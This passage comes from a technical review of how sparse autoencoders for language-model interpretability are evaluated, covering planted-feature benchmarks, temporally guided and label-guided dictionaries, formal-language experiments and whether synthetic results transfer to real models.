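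They compared these sizes with the limits of two earlier methods. IDOL, the nonlinear method of Li and colleagues, had a limit of 200 dimensions. iCITRIS, which uses interventions on the variables, did not scale beyond 16. IDOL repeatedly computes a table of derivatives that describes how each variable responds to the others. Song and colleagues estimate that each computation takes about ten seconds at several thousand dimensions. Training needs millions of these computations, and one million would take almost four months.

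This comparison is evidence that the linear method is practical, but it doesn't test how much of the recovery depends on token order, because both alternatives also use more information than an ordinary SAE does. A suitable control would be to train the same linear autoencoder on shuffled tokens, with the same penalties and number of latents.

The shuffled version might do fairly well, since independent component analysis does not depend on sample order. Order should still help. A lasting feature is a sum of many past noise terms, so its distribution is closer to normal than that of the noise. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. It is 3 for Laplace noise, but only 0.66 for a feature that receives such noise at each token and keeps 80% of its strength from one token to the next. Using the order to remove the part of the feature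 that is predictable from earlier tokens recovers the noise, which gives the method a clearer signal. A shuffled control would show how much this contributes to the MCC of 0.9.

Song and colleagues' experiments also leave Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE untested, since its loss does not estimate influences between features. Testing that loss on planted features could check the earlier prediction about a topic and a formatting state that last equally long.

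### Known patterns in real text

Song and colleagues also ran a semi-synthetic test, in which the text has a known pattern but the activations come from a language model. For the "appeals" and "affirmed" pattern, they collected legal and non-legal texts and looked for the strongest link between two latents that fired only in the legal set. They did the same for XML and email.

The baseline was to train standard SAEs and fit a regression that predicted each token's latent values from those at earlier tokens. The score was the coefficient of the chosen link divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients.

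| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Temporal method | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

The temporal method's links stood out much more, but sparsity alone raises this score, even if the links are wrong. Suppose one coefficient in 400 is 1 and the rest are zero. The standard deviation is about 0.05, so every nonzero link scores about 20, whether or not it matches a pattern in the text. The temporal method penalises the size of its coefficients, which pushes many of them towards zero. A regression with the same penalty would be a better baseline.

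The non-legal texts help rule out latents that respond to any kind of writing. The researchers know which words tend to follow one another but not how the language model represents them, so the texts don't provide a planted direction. The test can therefore support the claim that a link exists, but it doesn't show that either latent has the correct decoder direction.

### Agreement between dictionaries

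In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) guide several autoencoders trained on the same data by rewarding them for learning similar directions, a method they call mutual feature regularization. It needs no labels, pairs or token order, and it assumes that separate autoencoders are more likely to learn the same real feature than the same accidental one.

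The synthetic data had 512 features in 256 dimensions. Each TopK autoencoder had 512 latents, kept 36 of them active per example and trained on 100 million examples. The features belonged to 12 groups, but the paper describes the generator inconsistently. The procedure picks one group per example and draws three features from it, while the text says that 36 features are active. Drawing three from every group would give 36.

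The two versions create different correlations between features. If one group supplies all the active features, members of that group tend to fire together. If every group supplies three, members of the same group fire together slightly less often than chance, because only three can be active at once. Having 36 active latents is right for the second version but 12 times too many for the first.

In both versions, the planted features have similar firing rates. Marks and colleagues give each feature 1% less weight than the one before, but the generator chooses within groups of about 43, where the weights differ by a factor of only 1.5. If all 512 features competed, the first would be about 170 times as likely as the last. These data are therefore more like Korznikov and colleagues' equal-rate data, on which their TopK autoencoder found almost every feature, than their data with varied rates.

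Before adding the new signal, Marks and colleagues tested the assumption behind it. They trained two ordinary autoencoders and measured each latent's cosine similarity to its best match in the other dictionary and to its best match among the planted features. The correlation between these two similarities was 0.625. Agreement between the dictionaries therefore helps predict how well a latent matches a planted feature, but it accounts for only about 39% of the variation.

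Chance would produce little agreement, since a random direction in 256 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.19 with the closest of 512 others. Latents that agree strongly must therefore reflect either the data or a shared effect of training. Marks and colleagues found examples of the shared effect in latents that matched across the two autoencoders but did not match any planted feature well. These latents rarely fired, and each autoencoder had about 15 of them in some runs and about five in others.

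Runs with the larger cluster had many inactive latents early on, often within the first 100 training steps. Marks and colleagues restarted those runs with new random weights, which raised the correlation from 0.625 to 0.668. They then added the agreement term, which for two autoencoders is

Penalty = α × (1 − average best cosine)

The average is over the latents of one dictionary, each compared with its closest match in the other. Autoencoders with both restarts and the penalty recovered more of the planted features than ordinary ones did, and the false cluster disappeared.

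The restarts may account for much of this gain. Final reconstruction error differed by only 2.4% between restarts alone and restarts plus the penalty. Restarting uses no information about agreement, so the control for the penalty should also include restarts. However, reconstruction error is a weak guide to feature recovery, so comparing the recovered features directly would be more informative.

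The penalty is also zero for any two identical dictionaries, even if their directions are wrong. If the data favour the same wrong directions in every run, as uniform changes did in the paired example, the penalty will reinforce the error.

### Earlier experiments on images

Before researchers applied these ideas to language models, they tested them on images generated from known factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position. Locatello and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pairs of images that shared at least one factor, without telling the networks which factors were shared. For each pair, their method compared the two codes, treated the latents that differed least as shared, and gave those latents the same value in both codes. On several benchmark datasets, this was enough to reliably learn separate latents for the factors.

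*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble et al., 2021) studied factors that vary together by training 4,260 models, and found that the correlations in the data carried over into the latents. Training on pairs could correct this, as could adjusting a trained model afterwards with a small number of labels. The result supports the calculations about French and Paris, because extra information separated features that the original data had led the models to mix.

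These datasets have only a handful of factors, and each network has enough latents for all of them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about dictionaries that must leave most features without a latent. The datasets are harder than the synthetic activations in one way, because the map from factors to pixels is nonlinear.

In experiments on images, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello et al., 2020) found that a few labels could help select and train models even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. For synthetic activations, a short calculation shows why the kind of error should matter more than the number of errors.

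### Noisy labels and biased labels

Suppose A and B are perpendicular, independent features that each appear in 20% of examples with strength 1. A researcher again estimates A's direction from the difference between the two mean activations. The table shows the result with unlimited data.

| Labels for A | Difference between means | Cosine to A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00A | 1.00 |
| 10% of all labels flipped at random | 0.67A | 1.00 |
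| Also mark a fifth of B's appearances | 0.86A + 0.14B | 0.99 |
| Also mark half of B's appearances | 0.71A + 0.32B | 0.91 |
| Mark every appearance of A or B | 0.56A + 0.56B | 0.71 |
| Assigned at random | 0 | Undefined |

Randomly flipping labels shortens the difference but doesn't tilt it, because B remains equally common in both groups. It makes the estimate noisier when data are limited, but collecting more examples helps. Label errors that depend on B tilt the direction no matter how many examples there are. In the third row, about 3% of all examples have a wrong label and the direction shifts by 9.5 degrees, whereas flipping 10% of the labels at random causes no shift.

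Mistakes in human labels often depend on a related concept, so a planted-feature test that adds only random errors could make a label-guided method look more robust than it would be with human labels. Assigning labels at random is still useful as the shuffled control described earlier.

As in the French and Paris example, giving B its own latent can repair some tilts, so a full autoencoder may do better than the table suggests. The benefit would depend on how strictly training forces the labelled latent to follow its label. An experiment should vary both this strictness and the error rate.

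### Signals tested only when they were correct

The table compares the experiments on synthetic activations with the four requirements for a fair test.

| Signal | Matched unguided control | Correct signal | Deliberately wrong signal | Separate score for features without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | No; the baseline used the same pairs | Yes | No | No; every planted feature could change |
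| Token order | No; the alternatives were also guided | Yes | No | No; all features followed the temporal model |
| Agreement | Mostly; the ordinary autoencoders had no restarts | Not set by the experimenter | No, but a false cluster appeared | No; the penalty covered every latent |

The evidence for using pairs and token order therefore comes only from data on which the signal was correct. Agreement was sometimes wrong by accident, as with the false cluster. The evidence for using imprecise labels comes from images, where the networks and scores differ from those used in dictionary learning.

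A biased version of the paired experiment would be easy to run and has a definite prediction. Suppose B changes by exactly half as much as A in a share q of the pairs that change A, and stays fixed in the others. Let the planted directions be perpendicular, and let B also change alone often enough to keep its own direction. With the absolute-value penalty, tilting A's decoder direction towards B by an angle θ saves activity in the biased pairs and adds it in the others. The best angle satisfies

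sin θ = 2q − 1

for q between 0.50 and 0.72. Below this range, A's direction should remain correct. At q = 0.60, the tilt should be about 12 degrees. From 0.72 upwards, the learned direction should be A + 0.5B, with a tilt of 27 degrees. If this calculation is right, the sparse-shift autoencoder can tolerate a large minority of biased pairs, but its directions start to shift once they become the majority.

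## Experiments on trained networks with known variables

An experimenter who generates activations from a formula chooses every feature direction. With a trained network, the experimenter knows only the variables in the data, such as the depth of a bracket or the relation a question asks about. Training determines how the network represents these variables and whether it represents them at all. If no latent matches a variable, the dictionary may have missed it, the network may not have learned to represent it, or the experimenter may have listed the wrong variables.

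### A toy network with the wrong answer key

A small experiment on composed features ran into the last of these problems. The researchers planted four features in two sets, {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂}, like two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each set. A toy network learned to compress these inputs into two hidden units and reconstruct them. It stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the hidden activations. Most latents pointed along diagonals such as x₁ + y₁, which the researchers first interpreted as a failure to find the true features.

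In the first dataset, however, the two active features always had the same strength. Every activation therefore lay on a diagonal and could be reconstructed with one diagonal latent, whereas using the planted directions took two latents. Nothing in the activations indicated that x₁ and y₁ were separate features. After readers pointed this out, the lead researcher accepted that he had misidentified the dataset's true features.

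The researchers also tried independent strengths, and then inputs that usually contained only one feature. The table gives the average sum of absolute latent values for exact reconstruction, calculated for perpendicular axes of equal length and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Inputs | Planted directions | Diagonals | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly diagonals |
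| Two features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | Almost always diagonals |
| One feature in 75% of inputs, two in the rest | 0.63 | 0.77 | Planted directions more often, but not reliably |

Each row has a different explanation. With equal strengths, the answer key was wrong. With independent strengths, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted axes. Independent component analysis could find those axes, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the diagonals. In the last row, the penalty is lower for the planted directions, yet some runs still missed them, which suggests that optimisation failed.

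The researchers also added a loss term that penalized similar decoder directions. It didn't help, because the four planted directions have the same angles among themselves as the four diagonals do, so the term has the same value for both sets.

### Three formal languages

Networks trained on artificial languages give the experimenter more variables to check. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on strings from three grammars:

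- Dyck-2 consists of matched brackets of two types, such as ([])(). Its main variable is depth, the number of brackets still open.
- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three arguments. Its main variable is the number of expressions still needed. This count starts at 1, falls by 1 after a digit and rises by n − 1 after an operator with n arguments. For a two-argument operator, a one-argument operator and two digits, it goes 1, 2, 2, 1, 0.
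- English consists of simple sentences, with ten words for each of six parts of speech.

Each transformer had two blocks and 128-dimensional activations, and over 99% of the strings it generated were grammatical. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the first block. They inspected the latents by hand, guessed which variable each one represented and measured how strongly its value correlated with that variable.

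| Language | Variable | Correlation with best latent |
|---|---|---|
| English | Adverb | 0.999 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Verb | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.932 |
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |

These SAEs used no labels, so a network's use of a variable can be enough for an unguided dictionary to find a matching latent. The list omits nouns and pronouns, although the paper's main text mentions a latent for every part of speech.

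The Expr latent detects one value of the count, and the Dyck-2 latent detects whether depth has passed a threshold, so neither is quite the variable its grammar suggests. Scoring the dictionary only against depth would therefore underrate it. If depth were spread evenly over its range, a latent that fired on exactly the deepest 30% of tokens would have a correlation of only 0.79 with depth. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that each language may have several equivalent descriptions, and the transformer need not use the one chosen for scoring.

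The results also depended heavily on the training recipe. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with reconstructions and counted how often it still produced valid strings. For English, TopK autoencoders without normalisation averaged 92% valid strings, but normalising both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced this to 0.4%. Autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty averaged about 1% or less on English under every normalisation scheme.

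Even the successful English dictionary was hardly sparse. It allowed 128 of its 1,024 latents to be active on each token, and the activation itself has only 128 dimensions. As in Plascencia's experiment, a limit this loose does little to steer the dictionary toward the right directions.

### Matching latents that had no effect

A latent can follow a variable closely without affecting what the network does. To test for an effect, Menon and colleagues ran the transformer on the SAE's reconstructions while clamping one latent (holding it at a fixed value on every token). In the English grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, so a high value of the adjective latent should have produced more nouns, but the mix of parts of speech barely changed. In Expr, they clamped the "one more expression" latent on four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The transformer supplied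 exactly those numbers at every clamped value.

The transformer must use the adjective variable, even though clamping the matching latent has little effect. It almost always puts a noun after an adjective, and its second block receives only the output of the first, so that output must contain the information in some form. The clamped latent probably carries only a small part of it. If ten latents each supply a tenth of the shift that marks an adjective, any one of them can correlate almost perfectly with adjectives, yet clamping it changes little.

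The count in Expr is less clear. The second block can attend to every earlier token, so it might recompute the count instead of using the first block's version. Swapping whole activations between two strings with different counts would help to distinguish this explanation from a faulty latent. If the swap changed the output and the clamp did not, the problem would be the latent.

### A training term for causal effects

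Menon and colleagues responded by adding a guiding signal to the loss. For each token, they found the token in the same sequence with the most similar latent values. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values for the two tokens, and let g(z) be the next-token scores that the transformer produces when the decoded z replaces its activation. The new term is the mean squared difference between

g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂)

and

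λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Moving halfway from one token's latent values to the other's should therefore move the transformer's scores halfway too. The signal uses the fact that both tokens come from one sequence, but not their order, and it needs no labels.

Rotating the latent values and undoing that rotation in the decoder changes neither the new term nor the contrastive term in Temporal SAEs, so the new term alone cannot assign one latent to each part of speech.

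The term did change which latents appeared and what they did:

| Variable | Without the new term | With the new term |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, verbs, adverbs | Matching latents, no clear effect when clamped | Matching latents with predictable effects |
| Conjunctions | Matching latent | No matching latent |
| Expressions needed in Expr | Matching latent, no effect when clamped | No matching latent |
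| Depth in Dyck-2 | Matching latents | No matching latents |

Raising the adjective latent now made nouns more common, and raising the verb latent made verbs less common. But once the mix of words shifted noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply.

Menon and colleagues attribute the pattern to the form of the new term, which is smallest when g is linear. In this grammar, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb depends only on that word. The transformer can therefore compute its prediction from the word using the second block's feed-forward layer, which is closer to linear than attention is. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, which requires attention to earlier words. Brackets and expression counts also require attention. The signal therefore favoured variables that the transformer processes simply, whether or not they were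 the most important.

The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of partner matters. The new term is the only part of the loss that depends on the transformer's output, and that dependence alone might produce latents with causal effects. Pairing each token with a random one from another sequence would be a useful control.

### One latent for each relation

AlignSAE instead uses labels, reserving one latent for each labelled concept and leaving thousands free. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies of 1,000 people, then tested AlignSAE on it. Each person had six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The labels recorded which attribute each question was about.

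Yang and colleagues wrote four question templates for each relation and used two for training. For example, "Where was this person born?" might be used in training and "What is this person's birth city?" only in the test. They took activations from the last token of the question, just before the model answers. They trained the autoencoder for 100 epochs on reconstruction, then for 500 with the label terms included.

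At layer 6 of 12, the correct reserved latent was the most active of the six on every test question with familiar wording and on 91.2% of those with new wording. At layer 0, the same labels and loss gave only 23.8% and 16.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. So the labels could not make a latent encode information that was missing from the activations or too tangled for the encoder to extract. The autoencoder also worked fairly well with a larger set of 91 relations from a public database, where the correct latent was the most active on 75.7% of questions with new wording or new people.

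The new wording is only a mild test of whether the latents track meaning, because some training and test templates share words. For example, "What is this person's field of study?" was a training question, and "What field did this person study in?" was a test question.

Yang and colleagues also report that an ordinary SAE spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, while AlignSAE used about one. But for AlignSAE, their formula counts only the reserved latents, so the result could not exceed six and would miss any relation information in the free latents.

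### Whether the network used the relations

High accuracy shows that the activations contain the relation, but a plain linear classifier can show this without a dictionary. In Yang and colleagues' harder task, such a classifier identified the relation almost perfectly. A latent can also identify the relation when the model fails to use it correctly. On questions with new wording, the reserved latents identified the relation 91.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gave the right answer 80.9% of the time, so the latent was right and the answer was wrong on at least roughly one question in ten.

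The swap test gives better evidence that GPT-2 uses the learned directions. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-2 about one attribute of a person while adding the decoder direction for another, multiplied by a chosen strength. A swap succeeded if GPT-2 gave the second attribute of the same person. For example, adding the "university" direction during a question about someone's birth date changed the answer to Wesleyan University, which was correct for that person. Success at layer 6 was 54% at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The abstract reports 94.8%, which conflicts with the results table. The paper describes two versions of the intervention, which might account for the difference. One adds a direction, and the other replaces the whole activation with an edited reconstruction.

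Most failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, including 83% of those at strength 10. In one failure at that strength, GPT-2 named "Geography" as the major of someone who had studied physical therapy. So a strong push can change the kind of answer while disrupting the model's recall of facts about the person.

The swaps show that these directions can change which attribute GPT-2 retrieves. They do not show that GPT-2 had six such units before Yang and colleagues trained the autoencoder. Removing one loss term at a time makes the difference clearer:

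| Training | Correct latent most active, new wording | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No labelling term | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| No correlation penalty | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| No answer-prediction term | 17% | 72% | 100 |

Without the correlation penalty, the reserved latents usually identified the relation but had almost no control over the answer. Without the answer-prediction term, they identified the relation no better than chance, yet their directions could still change most answers. The chance-level identification is surprising because the labelling term directly rewards identifying the relation. A latent can therefore fire for the right relation without its decoder direction controlling the answer, and the reverse can also happen.

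The earlier calculations suggest why the correlation penalty matters so much for swaps. Without the penalty, a reserved latent can fire correctly even when its decoder direction is close to zero. The penalty tends to make the direction include everything that changes along with the relation. This helps swaps but also brings in incidental differences, such as the typical wording of the question, so a successful swap is not evidence that the direction is free of distortion.

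An experimenter could measure this distortion without knowing the true direction. They would train two dictionaries on the same frozen network, one using questions with balanced wording and the other using a set in which, for example, birth-date questions are usually formal. The angle between the two "birth date" directions, beyond the usual variation between training runs, would show how far the biased questions moved the latent.

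The harder task used 20 relations among 60 people, and each question combined two relations. GPT-2 had to name the person in the middle of the chain and then the person at the end. The reserved latents identified the correct relation at both steps on every question, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, 1.5–2.7% succeeded, close to the 1.7% expected from naming one of the 60 people at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that an edit at one position cannot redirect a computation that draws on many earlier tokens. AlignSAE also did better than the linear classifier's directions. The difference between mean activations would be a closer comparison, because classifier weights separate groups but don't necessarily describe how to move from one to the other.

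### Supervised dictionaries built from averages

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used averages of this kind to build a whole dictionary. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced which parts of GPT-2 do this, and their work suggested three variables to track: the name that appears once, the name that repeats, and which of the two comes first.

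For an activation a with overall mean m, the dictionary assumes that

a ≈ m + u_single + u_repeated + u_order

Each u is the mean activation for one value of a variable, minus the overall mean m. For example, the vector for "the single name is Mary" is the mean activation over sentences where that is true, minus m. Correlated features should cause little tilt, because the experimenter writes the sentences and can vary the names and their order almost independently.

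Makelov and colleagues tested the dictionary in three ways. They replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstructions to see whether GPT-2 could still do the task. They then removed the reconstructed part, keeping only the mean and the reconstruction error, to see whether performance collapsed. Finally, they edited one variable at a time, for example by subtracting the vector for "Mary" and adding the one for "Alice".

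They judged each edit against what GPT-2 did when it received the activation from a real sentence with the new name. This is stricter than checking for a desired answer, because the real sentence changes one variable and keeps the others fixed. A tilted direction would also change something else, which the test could detect if it affected GPT-2's prediction. The supervised dictionary performed well in all three tests.

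The supervised dictionary then served as a reference for unguided SAEs. SAEs trained on activations from the same task reconstructed the relevant information well, but those trained on general web text did not. Edits made using SAEs with a plain absolute-value penalty were much less accurate than edits made using the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when Makelov and colleagues could pick the best latents for each edit, whether or not they matched a named variable. Dictionaries with random, frozen decoder directions did much worse. So an unguided dictionary can support precise edits even if its latents don't match the supervised dictionary's one for one.

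Makelov and colleagues call the choice of variables a crucial modelling decision. They found that other choices worked no better, and one richer set of variables ended up approximating the original three. The supervised dictionary therefore gives evidence about whether a proposed description fits the network, but someone has to propose the description first.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) also fixed the concepts before training. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that generates images from text, and about 1,500 prompts that combined attributes such as hair colour, location and objects. Their autoencoder has no encoder. The experimenter's labels determine which concepts are active in each prompt, and each concept has a block of ten values. Training adjusts these values and the decoder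 to reconstruct the model's internal representation of each prompt.

The block of ten values adds less than it seems to. A concept's values are the same in every prompt that contains it, so the decoder always turns them into the same vector, u. The reconstruction is therefore just

x̂ = sum of u over the concepts in the prompt

El Harzli and colleagues suggest using larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but larger blocks could not help in this version because a single value per concept could produce exactly the same set of reconstructions. The method amounts to a linear regression on concept labels, so an unlabeled concept that correlates with a labeled one will still bias the result.

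To test the dictionary, El Harzli and colleagues changed brown hair to blond in settings where the training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them, though other details sometimes changed too. They acknowledge that this may be an easy case. In the prompts they print, the hair colour comes near the beginning, so the learned vector may do little more than replace one word's representation. The dictionary also has no encoder, so it cannot be used to find which concepts a new, unlabelled prompt contains.

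### Known concepts and unknown ones

If simple averages work this well for known variables, dictionary learning may be more useful for finding unknown ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot name it in advance as the answer to a question, even if it is familiar once found. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline and learn from a dictionary that surprise matters.

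Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from whether researchers start with a known concept or use the dictionary to find candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those using SAE latents did no better than those using the activations directly. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model discuss a chosen concept. Both groups began with the concept. In the successes that Peng, Movva and colleagues cite, researchers used dictionaries to list candidates, such as topics that predict a politician's party or the steps a model goes through when adding numbers.

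Part of Peng, Movva and colleagues' explanation is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This limits how well any classifier can do with it, though a dictionary could still make the remaining information easier to use when there are few labelled examples. They also note that SAEs have had some recent success with known concepts, and they don't rule out further success.

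The formal-language results make the division less clear, because a researcher can know a variable without knowing how the network represents it. Labels for bracket depth would train a latent to rise steadily with depth. The unguided dictionary instead found latents that switched on past a threshold, which a researcher who started with labels might never have looked for. Makelov and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing their variables, and relied on earlier research into how GPT-2 does the task. Discovery can therefore be useful even when the experimenter wrote the grammar that generated the data.

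There is also a case for putting labels into a dictionary instead of using them separately. A free latent for a correlated feature can correct the labelled direction, as in the French and Paris example. The researcher knows in advance which latent to monitor or change, and the free latents remain available for discovery. Yang and colleagues' reserved latents avoid the search for known concepts through thousands of candidates needed with an ordinary SAE.

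Whether this works depends on the free latents. AlignSAE's correlation penalty discourages them from representing the features that could correct a labelled direction, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the free latents with known variables. The formal languages would be well suited to this comparison. An experimenter could label adjectives and verbs, leave adverbs and conjunctions unlabelled, and compare the result with an unguided dictionary of the same size and sparsity. If the guided dictionary still had latents for adverbs and conjunctions, one dictionary could serve both purposes. If it didn't, it would be better to train the dictionary without labels and use a separate classifier for the known concepts.

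## What carries over to language models

Planted-feature tests are useful for interpretability only if they help predict how a method will behave on a language model, where nobody can check the answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures carry over as a lower bound, since a method that fails when features are linear by construction has little chance of working on a real model. They expect researchers to test successful methods on language models as well.

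### How much a failure or a success should count

If methods that work on language models would almost certainly pass the synthetic test, then failing it is strong evidence against a method. But if the synthetic data are harder than real activations, good methods will fail too.

Suppose a researcher initially gives a method a 30% chance of working on language models. An easy test passes 95% of the methods that work on language models and 60% of those that don't. A harsh test passes 40% and 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but Bayes' rule then gives:

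| Test | Chance of working after a failure | Chance of working after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 40% |
| Harsh | 22% | 63% |

Failing the easy test nearly rules the method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works, because many methods that are useless on language models also pass. Success on the harsh test is stronger evidence, while failure is weaker evidence against the method. The lower-bound argument therefore requires synthetic data that are easier than real activations in every respect that affects the method, not only in having linear features.

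### Could the synthetic data be harsher than a real model?

Linear features can still be hard to find if they overlap heavily or if many fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their activations to that of activations in a layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how correlated and hierarchical those features are.

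To compare overlap, they measure the cosine between each planted direction and its nearest neighbour, which averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304-dimensional activations. For N random directions in D dimensions, the average is roughly

√(2 ln N / D)

This gives 0.16 for SynthSAEBench and 0.13 for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B. (The paper's printed approximation omits the 2, but the value of 0.15 does not depend on it.) Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a million features would still give 0.11, so the comparison doesn't require a good estimate of the number of features.

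It leaves out how many features are active at once. The interference calculated earlier depends on the ratio of active features to dimensions, so the last column below gives the number of active features that would produce the same interference in Gemma-2-2B.

| Data | Active features | Dimensions | Equivalent in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 34 | 768 | 102 |
| Plascencia | up to 8 | 64 | up to 288 |
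| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 461 |

In his audit of benchmarks, Chanin uses a standard SAE for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B that has about 125 active latents per token. If each active latent were one true feature, SynthSAEBench would have slightly less interference than the model, and the other two datasets would have much more. But researchers partly choose the number of active latents, and they have trained other SAEs on the same layer with averages of 20, 50 and 100. If the true number of active features is 20, even SynthSAEBench has more interference than the model.

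Real features may also have directions that make them easier to tell apart than planted features. The toy network described earlier, for example, gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. SynthSAEBench has many features that never occur together, but its generator chooses directions without regard to which features fire together. A trained network could also make the task harder, for instance by giving related concepts similar directions.

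The evidence that a failure carries over to language models is strongest when researchers know its cause and can look for that cause there. Researchers studying feature hedging predicted a shift from two planted features, then added latents to a language-model SAE to look for it. The failure of matching pursuit is less certain to carry over because it depends on chance alignment between activations and wrong directions, which weakens as the number of dimensions grows.

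### Patterns that also appear on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their argument with five patterns that researchers had already seen in language-model SAEs and that reappear on SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit has good reconstruction but poor latents.
- Supervised classifiers detect features better than SAE latents do.
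- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

This is evidence that the synthetic data resemble language-model activations in ways that affect SAEs, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs perform as they do for the same reasons on both. For instance, SynthSAEBench contains many nested features, and the Matryoshka design encourages an SAE's first latents to represent general concepts. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on both kinds of data could come from hierarchy in both, or from hierarchy in one and something else in the other.

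None of the five patterns involves a guiding signal. SynthSAEBench draws every activation independently, so neighbouring examples are no more alike than any other two. A Temporal SAE trained on this data would receive an uninformative signal, as in the shuffled control for guided methods. Poor results there would not be evidence about its performance on text. To apply the lower-bound argument to a guided method, researchers need a generator that includes the relevant signal.

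### How activations change along a text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured a property that such a generator would have to reproduce. They took activations from two language models reading text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. At each position in the sequence, they estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they vary locally. It rose steadily with position, but stayed almost constant in a comparison signal built to have the same statistics at every position.

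This is probably because later tokens have more context, so more features can be active. Dimension is only a rough guide to the number of features, because two features that always rise and fall together add only one dimension. Still, most synthetic data have the same average number of active features at every position in the sequence. A generator could instead plant 20 active features near the start of a sequence and 60 near the end. A TopK autoencoder with a fixed limit of 40 would have too many active latents early on and too few later. BatchTopK could adjust, because its limit is an average across many tokens.

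Lubana and colleagues also found that a context of 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. They measured this by finding the weighted sum of past activations that comes closest to the current one. Choosing the weights requires the current activation, so the result doesn't mean that the past predicts 80% of the next activation's variance. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random activation's variance. Past tokens from an unrelated document would capture more, because activations vary more along some directions than others. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to reconstruct activations from context alone, it explained 29–40% of the variance, compared with 71–78% for a TopK autoencoder.

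From these measurements, they argue that ordinary SAEs wrongly assume that concepts are independent over time. The loss of an ordinary SAE is a sum over tokens, which corresponds to a Bayesian prior with no links between tokens, but this doesn't force the learned latents to be independent. Shuffling the tokens leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises persistence. A latent for "chess" will stay active throughout a chess article if every activation in the article contains the chess direction.

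The lack of token order in SynthSAEBench does little harm to a test of unguided autoencoders, provided that the individual activations are realistic. But a test of temporal guidance needs token order, because that is the information the method is supposed to use.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Success on linear features may not transfer to language models if they represent some concepts with more than one direction. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight next to 11 p.m. The circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction represents the time.

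Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, using at most two at once. If only one latent may be active at a time, each one has to cover its own section of the circle. With even spacing, 4 latents explain 82% of the variance, 8 explain 95% and 16 explain 99%. Eight latents therefore reconstruct the circle well, but they split one continuous concept into eight three-hour windows, so two times a few minutes apart can activate different latents.

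Lubana and colleagues state a general version of this. If activations lie on a smooth surface and there are no more active latents than the surface has dimensions, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of latents for nearby points. As printed, the claim is slightly too broad. A straight line away from zero has dimension one, and a single latent can reconstruct every point on it without switching. The claim holds only if the surface is curved or there are strictly fewer active latents than the surface has dimensions.

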